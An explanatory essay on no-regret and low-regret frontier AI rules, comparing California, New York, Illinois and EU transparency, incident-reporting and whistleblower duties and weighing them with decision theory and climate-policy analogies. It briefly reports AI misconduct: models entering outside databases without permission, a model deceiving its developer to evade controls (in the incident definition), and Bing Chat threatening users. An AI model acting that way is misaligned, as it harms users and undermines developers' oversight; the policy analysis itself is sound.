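# No-regret and low-regret measures in frontier AI regulation

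## What no-regret and low-regret AI rules are

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law aimed at companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first such statute in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act puts comparable duties on developers of the largest models. These laws mainly require developers to share information. Developers must disclose how they deal with severe risks and notify a government office of serious incidents, and most of the laws also protect employees who report dangers. Supporters often describe such duties as no-regret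 or low-regret, because a government that adopts them should have little reason to regret it, even if frontier AI proves far less dangerous than some people expect.

The qualification matters because researchers disagree about the size of the danger. The three state laws all define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Some researchers think models are close to making such an event possible, while others think the possibility is remote.

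Legislators have to choose rules anyway, and doing nothing is also a choice. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and other researchers, describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts early may entrench policies that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. The report adds that some hypothetical risks are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. These incidents make it hard to defend an estimate of zero risk for cyberattacks, but they do not show how large the gap is between breaking into a database and causing fifty deaths.

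### Two definitions

A no-regret measure is a rule that is worth its costs even if the feared risk turns out to be nil, because it brings enough other benefits, such as fewer misleading claims to customers. A low-regret measure has a net cost if the risk is nil, but a small one compared with the losses it may prevent if the risk is real. The word "regret" comes from decision theory, where it means how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances.

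Let C be a rule's yearly cost and B its ordinary yearly benefits. Let L be the loss the rule would avert in a year when the feared danger occurs, and p the probability of such a year. A rule is no-regret if B is at least as large as C, whatever the value of p. A rule is low-regret if B falls short of C by an amount that is small relative to L. On a simple expected-value test, a low-regret rule is worth adopting if p × L exceeds C − B.

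Suppose a rule costs the industry $20 million a year and brings $5 million in ordinary benefits, so it loses $15 million a year if the danger isn't real. If the rule would avert $10 billion of damage in a bad year, it pays for itself when the chance of such a year is above 0.15 percent. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 should reject the rule, because the expected saving is only $1 million a year. A skeptic about AI risk can therefore consistently oppose a low-regret rule, but has no such reason to oppose a no-regret rule.

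L is also easy to overstate, because it includes only the loss that the rule itself would prevent, which may be a small part of the total. A reporting rule, for example, prevents no loss if nobody reads the reports.

Advocates often switch from the no-regret definition to the low-regret one. They begin by claiming that a rule is cheap and would be worth having even if there were no risk of catastrophe. When asked what the benefits would be in that case, they name the catastrophe that the rule might help prevent. This may be a good argument for a low-regret rule, but advocates still have to persuade people who think p is tiny.

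A subtler version of the argument is that rules can produce useful evidence. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) granted that views differ on whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks, and argued that disclosure could help policymakers find out whether further regulation is warranted. This benefit is option value, the value of keeping the ability to act later, once more is known. It can exist even if the danger is not real, since good evidence of safety could spare the industry heavier rules. But the question has to be open, because someone already certain that there is no risk would gain from the evidence only if it changed other people's minds. Anthropic also had an interest in the proposal. It described the document it wanted the law to require as akin to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so compliance would have cost Anthropic less than it would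 have cost a competitor starting from nothing.

### The three usual candidates

Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing employees who report a danger or a breach of the law to a regulator, or to a manager who can fix the problem, and from using contracts to silence them. The company pays for notices and perhaps an internal reporting channel, and otherwise bears a cost only when someone comes forward. Even if AI never causes a catastrophe, the case for protection is that insiders are best placed to notice when a company misdescribes its testing or security, and customers and investors are better off knowing. Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own safety policy, so that existing whistleblower law would cover anyone who exposed the lie.

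Incident reporting rules require a company to tell a government office, within a fixed time, when a specified kind of harm or near-disaster occurs. An office that receives reports from every developer can notice a fault common to several of them, which no single company would see. The ordinary benefits of reporting depend almost entirely on which events companies must report.

A transparency requirement obliges a company to publish information about its safety practices, tests and models, or to give it to the government. The company usually has to produce a safety framework, describing the severe risks it tracks and what it does about them, and a report on each new model. Readers include competitors, researchers and business customers. In the findings that open SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), California's legislature named accountability, competition and public trust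 as benefits of transparency. None of these benefits depends on a catastrophe occurring, but the legislature did not quantify them.

### What the laws require

Two of the four laws are in force as of December 2026. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's duties for the largest models date from August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does most of Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

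The state laws bind any "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, explains that the EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, though the Commission's AI Office can grant waivers.

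| Duty | Law | Who receives the information | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | California | Public; Office of Emergency Services | At or before a model's release | $1 million per violation |
| | New York | Public; Department of Financial Services | At or before release | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| | Illinois | Public; state emergency agency | At or before release; safety framework from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
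| | EU | AI Office; public summary where necessary | By release, under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Incident reporting | California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| | New York | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
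| | Illinois | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| | EU | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | California | Attorney General, federal authority or manager | None | No set fine; employee can sue |
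| | New York | No provision in the RAISE Act | | |
| | Illinois | Emergency agency, Attorney General, federal authority or manager | None | No set fine in the act |
| | EU | Competent authorities | None | Remedies under the EU Whistleblowing Directive |

All three state laws apply these fines only to large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report an incident, but it faces no fine under these acts if it fails to.

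SB 53 requires transparency but leaves the substance to the company. A large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including the capability thresholds it chooses, its cybersecurity for unreleased models and the risks of using its own models internally. It must then follow the framework and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same document, except that it must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Each new model also needs a short report. For a smaller frontier developer, this contains little more than a website, a contact route, the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from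 internal use, by default every three months.

Much of this was already common practice. California's legislature found that the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently or in enough detail, and the law accepts an existing model card or system card as compliance. That keeps C low. It also limits the rule's benefits, because requiring a firm to do what it already does can achieve little beyond preventing it from stopping.

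The EU asks developers for more information but makes less public. Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duties in general terms, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), spells out one way to meet them. Developers that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. A signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report must also describe the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

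The laws differ most in what counts as a reportable incident. Under the state laws, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If frontier AI is as safe as skeptics believe, hardly anything will meet this definition. Developers would then spend little on the reporting duty beyond monitoring for incidents, but the duty would also bring little benefit, so it fits the low-regret definition better than the no-regret one.

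The EU's Code covers ordinary harms. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send interim reports at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of root causes, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Officials could learn a good deal from these reports even if no catastrophe occurred, so the EU version has a stronger case for ordinary benefits than the states' version, but it also requires far more paperwork than the "short and plain statement" the states ask for.

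State laws set a shorter deadline for imminent risks of death or serious injury, which a developer must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering them. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the states will publish anonymized summaries each year, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

SB 53's whistleblower section protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted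 the same way without the report. Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies the internal channel and the definition of covered employees but leaves out that shift in the burden of proof. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

Kodama and Chen summarize the EU Code as a commitment not to retaliate, but the Code only lists non-retaliation among examples of a healthy risk culture. The EU Whistleblowing Directive gives firmer protection, as they also note, and since August 2026 it has covered employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Considerable gaps remain, but the narrow scope also keeps the employer's costs down.

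### Heavier rules

Few people call licensing, mandatory approval before release or fixed technical safeguards low-regret. Licensing requires a company to get the government's permission before it develops models. Mandatory approval requires an agency to clear each model before release. Fixed safeguards are particular protections written into law, such as a set method of storing model weights. The main burdens of these rules fall on harmless and dangerous models alike, and delaying a harmless model has almost no benefit. The rules also risk lock-in, where an early choice makes better later choices difficult or impossible. Anthropic raised this objection to rigid government standards, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

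Defenders of licensing reply that refusing a license stops a dangerous model from reaching the public, while disclosure alone does not. If p is high, a heavy rule that averts most of a huge loss is better than a light one that averts a little of it. Whether this argument holds depends on the size of the danger, so showing that a light rule carries little regret does not settle it.

American legislators have so far moved toward the lighter rules. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to that fight. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the first draft of the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line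 with the law California had since enacted (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Such a consensus is evidence that the rules are politically acceptable, but not that their benefits exceed their costs.

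A few provisions in the four laws are borderline. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and neither act requires a developer to pass a safety test before filing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, and large developers also share the cost of running the scheme, whether or not any danger exists.

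Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in a US state AI law. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the transparency section of the act, including the duty to follow its own framework. The audit does not cover whether the model is safe enough to release.

The EU comes closest to a heavy rule. Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and to secure their models adequately, so a company that discloses risks but does nothing to reduce them breaks the law. How much this costs depends on how strictly the Commission interprets those words. But the Code does not require approval before release. Developers must submit the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the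 developer sends an interim report first.

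## The decision theory of regulating before a risk is known

There is no agreed figure for the chance of a catastrophe from frontier AI, so a government cannot use simple arithmetic to check whether a low-regret rule is worth adopting. Decision theory offers several ways to choose without such a figure, but they can lead to different choices from the same facts.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski set out the standard framework. A decision-maker lists the available actions and the possible states of the world (here, how large the risk really is), then works out how each action would turn out in each state. The next step is to discard any dominated action, meaning one for which some other action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Almost all researchers accept this step. There are reasonable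 ways to choose among the remaining actions, but no single best one.

A decision-maker who minimizes expected cost weights each action's cost in each state by the probability of that state and picks the action with the lowest total. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, the decision-maker needs no probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested what became known as minimax regret, in which the decision-maker picks the action whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

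Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners of flood defences and energy networks often prefer minimax regret to maximin. If one scenario is a disaster whatever the planner does, it determines the decision under maximin, even if the planner's choice barely changes what happens in it. Regret counts only the part of the loss that the choice can affect. They compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three possible decisions and costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret gave an average cost of 0.329, a small improvement on the 0.343 from minimizing the worst-case cost. Climate economists also use minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks emissions policies by their largest regret across different models of the climate and the economy.

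### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative, in billions of dollars a year, and real compliance costs and side benefits may be quite different. Suppose the risk from frontier AI is either small, causing no serious damage, or large, causing damage of 100 if AI is unregulated. A government can do nothing, adopt light information rules such as incident reporting and transparency requirements, or adopt strict rules such as licensing. The light rules cost companies 0.5 and bring 0.2 in side benefits, a net cost of 0.3, and prevent 20 of the damage if the risk is large. The strict rules cost 30, mainly through delayed or abandoned products, and prevent 60 of the damage if the risk is large.

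| | Total cost if risk is small | Total cost if risk is large | Regret if risk is small | Regret if risk is large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Light rules | 0.3 | 80.3 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Strict rules | 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The best choice is no rule if the risk is small, at a cost of 0, and strict rules if it is large, at a cost of 70. The regret of each option is its cost minus the cost of the best choice for that level of risk. Light rules have the lowest maximum regret, 10.3, compared with 30 for both no rule and strict rules, so a government using minimax regret adopts light rules. A government using maximin adopts strict rules, because their highest cost is 70, compared with 80.3 for light rules and 100 for no rule.

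Let p be the chance that the risk is large. The expected cost is 100p with no rule, 0.3 + 80p with light rules, and 30 + 40p with strict rules. Light rules cost less than no rule when 20p exceeds 0.3, that is, when p is above 1.5 percent. They cost less than strict rules when 40p is less than 29.7, that is, when p is below about 74 percent. People who put the chance at 3 percent and at 60 percent should therefore both choose light rules, but someone who puts it at 1 percent should oppose them.

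In this example the light rules are low-regret but not no-regret, because they lose 0.3 if the risk is small. They would be no-regret only if their side benefits reached 0.5. Light rules would then dominate having no rule, since their loss would be the same if the risk is small and lower if it is large. Every method described above would favor light rules over no rule, without any need to estimate p.

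Measures called "low-regret" usually have low regret only if the risk is small. If the risk is large, light rules still leave 80 of the 100 in damage, and a government that goes no further has a regret of 10.3, about 34 times its regret in the small-risk case.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The choice under minimax regret depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 100, and the rules prevented the same shares of it, the total cost in a disaster would be 1,000 with no rule, 800.3 with light rules and 430 with strict rules. The largest regrets would be 570, 370.3 and 30, respectively, so minimax regret would favor strict rules, as it does whenever the damage exceeds roughly 149. Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen action can vary markedly with the states that the decision-maker considers. Anderson and Zachary similarly object that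 minimax methods often replace arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Minimax regret lets a government avoid specifying p, but the government then has to decide how bad a disaster to consider.

The choice also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds a pause on frontier development, which removes the risk entirely but costs 45 in lost benefits whether or not the risk is real. The best cost in the large-risk case is now 45, so the largest regrets become 55 for no rule, 35.3 for light rules, 30 for strict rules and 45 for the pause. The government switches from light rules to strict rules because of an option that it doesn't choose. Anderson and Zachary point out that this weakness lets people game the process. An advocate of strict rules could get them adopted by adding a pause to the list, and an opponent could prevent this by keeping the pause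 off. Comparing expected costs avoids the problem, because adding an option doesn't change how the others rank.

The most doubtful figure is the 20 in damage that light rules prevent. If they prevented only 1, their largest regret would be 29.3, which is below 30, so minimax regret would still favor them. But their expected cost would be lower than that of no rule only if the chance of a large risk were above 30 percent. Minimax regret can thus favor a rule that hardly works, merely because it is the middle option.

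### When nobody can name a probability

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, examines cases where regulators know what might happen but cannot say how likely it is. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from measurable risk. Sunstein thinks such uncertainty is real, and gives the example that nobody has a good basis for putting a number on the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. But Sunstein also thinks pure cases are rare. More often, regulators can place a probability within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent.

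A regulator can sometimes choose a rule knowing only a range of possible benefits or probabilities. Sunstein notes that if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without estimating the probabilities within that range. In the worked example, a regulator who is sure only that the chance of a large risk lies between 2 and 60 percent should adopt light rules. A range of 0.1 to 5 percent doesn't settle the choice, because it includes the break-even point of 1.5 percent.

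Some writers prefer maximin where the uncertainty is deeper. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) argues for using it for AI. The paper responds to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson, a law professor, cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10 percent or more, and says that regulators need not wait for a precise figure. But a 10 percent estimate doesn't always support strict rules. In the worked example, strict rules cost 34 on average at that probability, while light rules cost 8.3. If the damage is 1,000, strict rules cost less, at 70 against 80.3. Extinction would be far worse, so Tokson's conclusion holds if strict rules would prevent a substantial share of the danger.

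Sunstein is more cautious about maximin. Everyone should buy a precaution against catastrophe if it costs $1, but real precautions cost more, and eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and income. A society that paid to remove every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for hazards that are 90 percent likely. Sunstein finds maximin most sensible when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, neither option offers much larger gains, and the safer option doesn't cost too much. Light AI rules easily meet the cost condition, but they improve the worst case only from 100 to 80.3 in the example, so the argument for cheap insurance against catastrophe supports them only weakly.

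### What learning adds

The example has so far allowed the government only one decision. Light rules may also reveal whether the risk is large, and the government can then choose again. With a 10 percent chance of a large risk, the expected cost is 10 with no rule and 8.3 with light rules alone. If the light rules reveal a large risk in time to impose strict rules, the cost is 0.3 in every case and a further 70 if the risk is large, so the expected cost falls to 0.3 + 0.1 × 70, or 7.3.

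Learning is therefore worth 1.0, or $1 billion a year. A government that knew the truth from the start would pay 7.0 on average, so light rules with timely learning come close to the best possible result. Their largest regret falls from 10.3 to 0.3, so they are now "low-regret" in both cases. Even if light rules prevented no damage directly and only produced evidence, they would still beat having no rule at a 10 percent risk, provided that they gave a timely warning more than one time in ten.

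These figures assume that a warning comes early enough and that someone acts on it. For that to happen, companies must be required to report the relevant facts, officials must read the reports, and lawmakers must be able to pass strict rules before the damage occurs. Most incidents that the American state laws cover involve a death or injury that has already happened, so those reports may come late. Test results and reports from employees could come earlier.

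*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a small pilot. A company that waits keeps its choices open but learns nothing about how the technology works in its own business, while a company that runs a pilot learns this at a small cost. The study also notes that a later choice is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. Light rules resemble the pilot, but a legislature that could not pass strict rules even after alarming evidence has no option to preserve, so its light rules are worth only what they achieve directly.

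*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the problem more formally and reaches a conclusion less favorable to information rules. In the model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The company doesn't bear the full harm, or captures an outsized share of the gains, so it is more willing to take risks than society is.

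They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company learns privately and however strong its appetite for risk within the model. The limit caps how far the technology can scale in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives. A company that goes slower than the cap keeps the option to stop if bad news comes, which also benefits society. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows that without hard limits the worst-case outcome can be arbitrarily bad, because a company may stay optimistic enough to continue when society, seeing the same evidence, would stop.

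Information rules impose no cap, so they are not enough under this analysis. But the proof concerns guarantees against the worst case, and the model does not estimate how likely that case is. Regulators would also have to decide what "scale" means for AI. Disclosure would still help because the regulator sets the cap based on what it knows, so better reports would allow a better cap.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

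The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same evidence dilemma as the Carnegie researchers and says it persists partly because developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves. One response is to demand evidence first. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in 2024 that governments should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

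Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting can stop the evidence from being gathered. Companies decide what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers also advise companies against writing dangers down, because plaintiffs can use internal documents against them in court. A government that requires no documentation until it sees proof of danger may be waiting for records that no company has a reason to create.

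Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, such as a ban on certain models, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for governments, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar approach to uncertain risks, recommending public transparency, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events.

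The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, even though they think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse. The camps still disagree about whether governments should compel disclosure and how much evidence should trigger the next step.

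Casper and colleagues are less convincing on cost. They say the worst likely result of a reporting rule is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended, which they call "practically negligible" next to the list of risks AI poses to society. That comparison assumes the risks are real. Their account of companies' incentives also points to a problem with weak disclosure laws. A company worried about what its documents might reveal could respond to a reporting duty by testing less or describing its results vaguely, unless the law also specifies which tests to run.

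### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI build a full strategy on the argument from learning. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their program includes transparency and reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft, and faster hiring of experts. The strategy is "radical" because they would have governments devote almost unlimited money and political effort to it. The only downside they treat as serious is harm to innovation.

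Winter and Bullock's published essay rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second is that what such AI could do, its benefits and risks, and the best way to govern it are all profoundly uncertain. The third is that a technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology arrives to start. A preview version listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of such AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published version omits it, so people who expect AI to do more harm than good can also accept the argument, although Winter and Bullock still say they lean on the historical pattern that new technologies usually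 bring a net benefit.

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about the next ten years. Winter and Bullock accept that if AI progress levels off, their policies "would mostly be redundant", so by the usual definitions their strategy is low-regret. They also argue that a 5 percent chance of helping would justify spending on a measure many times over, even with a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted. This expected-cost argument weighs the spending against an enormous loss, so it would support nearly any measure that might help and gives a government little guidance on which to fund first.

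They are firmer about the burden on companies, which they call negligible. Their best example is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. When the department asked for comments, none of these companies objected to the basic idea, although some asked for changes. They expect whistleblower protection to burden companies with little more than a slight rise in the cost of fighting frivolous lawsuits.

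The email estimate leaves out the work of producing the information to be reported. Under the proposed rule, companies would report the results of safety tests and details of security measures, which costs little only if they already have them. Winter and Bullock themselves describe audits, their proposed next step, as "not quite as light-touch". Their claim is strongest for rules that require little and apply to a few rich companies. Even then the cost is negligible, not zero, which is why economists tend to be wary of claims of free benefits.

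### Ratchets, lock-in and displacement

Critics of radical optionality worry that a government will use whatever powers it acquires, an objection Winter and Bullock describe as a regulator who receives a hammer and starts to imagine nails. Light rules might also ratchet upward, because they create an agency with staff and a budget, and each further duty then looks like a small addition. Winter and Bullock lend this worry some support when they write that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect and recommend audits once disclosure rules are in place, a step Illinois has already taken. But rules can also loosen, as when New York narrowed the RAISE Act before it took effect.

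Even an unlikely ratchet can cancel the advantage of light rules. In the 10 percent case, light rules with timely learning cost 7.3 and no rule costs 10. Suppose light rules also create some chance, r, that the government imposes strict rules by mistake when the risk is small. Each such mistake costs 30, and the risk is small 90 percent of the time, so the expected cost rises by 27r. At r = 10 percent, light rules lose their whole advantage. If the government learns nothing from the light rules, they lose it at an r of about 6 percent.

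Bullock (2026), in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*, concedes that nobody can promise that governments will never abuse new powers, but argues that companies may gain from a capable regulator. If public demand for regulation suddenly surges, a government that understands the technology can write targeted rules, while one that doesn't may write clumsy ones. Winter and Bullock's joint essay adds that elected officials should supervise the agencies and that powers to collect information are hard to abuse. They left expanded emergency powers out of their program because they fear misuse, and cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. Casper and colleagues also argue that if reporting rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers. This is reassuring only if evidence, rather than the mere existence of an agency, drives the later rules.

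Bullock's reply depends on a forecast that governments without light rules would eventually overreact. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, similarly predicts that policymakers who fail to invest in society's resilience now will later take harsher and less effective measures. If these forecasts are right, r should count only the extra chance of a mistake that light rules create, which could be zero or negative. Nobody has measured that extra chance for AI.

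Lock-in can also come from the details of a law. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Winter and Bullock, this threshold would have been out of date within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system. They suggest letting an agency define which models a law covers, since agencies can revise a definition faster than legislatures. But this also gives the agency more power, which is what the critics fear.

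People who think the danger is close worry instead that strict rules will come too late. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that transparency laws were the right place to start and would provide the evidence for binding rules later. *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, in the AI news outlet Transformer, responded that this looked "dangerously naive" if powerful AI was one or two years away, as Amodei estimated, because governments move slowly. If the danger arrives before strict rules can, the benefit of learning disappears and the cost in the large-risk case goes back to 80.3.

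Light rules could also displace stronger ones. Legislators might pass a disclosure law and consider the problem solved, or Congress might pass weak federal rules in exchange for a ban on stronger state laws. Winter and Bullock oppose broad bans of that kind because they doubt that Congress, which enacted only 27 laws in 2023, would repeal one or pass substantial AI rules to fill the gap. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock advise people who favor strict rules to support light ones anyway and keep campaigning, since a treaty against frontier AI or a halt to data center construction has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

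The more damage light rules prevent by themselves, the less it matters if they displace strict rules. Suppose light rules made strict rules politically impossible, and that without light rules a government facing a large risk would have imposed strict rules in time with probability s. At a 10 percent chance of a large risk, the expected cost would be 10 − 3s without light rules and 8.3 with them, so light rules would be the better choice unless s was above about 57 percent. But if light rules prevented only 5 of the 100 in damage instead of 20, the expected cost with them would be 9.8, and they would be the worse choice if s was 7 percent or higher.

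## The objection that nothing is free, tested on climate cost models

Long before anyone regulated frontier AI, climate economists argued over whether a policy can cost nothing, and the term "no regrets" was central to their dispute.

### The climate definition

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research. *No Regrets Options*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, defines such options as ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions that have a negative net cost, meaning that their direct or indirect benefits exceed the cost of carrying them out. By convention, these benefits exclude avoided climate damage. An electric car that costs less over its lifetime than a gasoline car would qualify on those savings alone. The definition of a no-regret AI rule follows the same convention.

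The IPCC also mentioned a wider definition, under which a no-regrets policy must not rule out even better outcomes later, for example through lock-in, but said that cost studies had not used it. An AI disclosure law that paid for itself but displaced stronger rules might meet the narrow definition but fail the wider one.

No-regrets options can exist only if markets or institutions work badly, for instance because buyers lack information or firms face little competition. A government must also be able to correct the failure at a cost no greater than the gain, and choose to do so. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* named other possible sources of free emissions cuts, including side benefits such as cleaner local air, and carbon tax revenue that governments could use to lower more harmful taxes. It also reported the objection that governments should remove harmful taxes anyway, so climate policy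 deserves no credit for the tax gain. Some benefits claimed for AI rules face the same objection. If it is worth protecting employees who expose false claims to customers, a state could protect them in every industry without a frontier AI law.

### The free-lunch objection

Economists who build "top-down" models of the whole economy generally accept that if a measure saves money, people should already have adopted it. They assume that the economy is efficient to begin with, so any cut in emissions means giving something else up. "Bottom-up" studies price measures one by one, usually assuming that the economy wastes some of its resources, and they often find cuts that pay for themselves.

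Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023), writing in *Science*, calculated how much of the gap between the two approaches comes from this assumption. The IPCC's 2022 estimates compare the lifetime monetary costs of 43 activities, such as building renewable energy plants and making buildings more efficient, with those of standard technologies. Together, the activities that save money would cut global emissions in 2030 by 16 percent. The consulting firm McKinsey had reached almost the same figure in 2009. Three leading economic models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, include no free cuts.

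At costs of up to $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the IPCC's figures imply a 43 percent cut, compared with an average of 26 percent in the three models. Without the 16 percentage points that the IPCC counts as free, its figure falls to 27 percent. Kotchen and colleagues found that the two approaches differ by less than 2 points at costs between $20 and $50 once the free cuts are removed.

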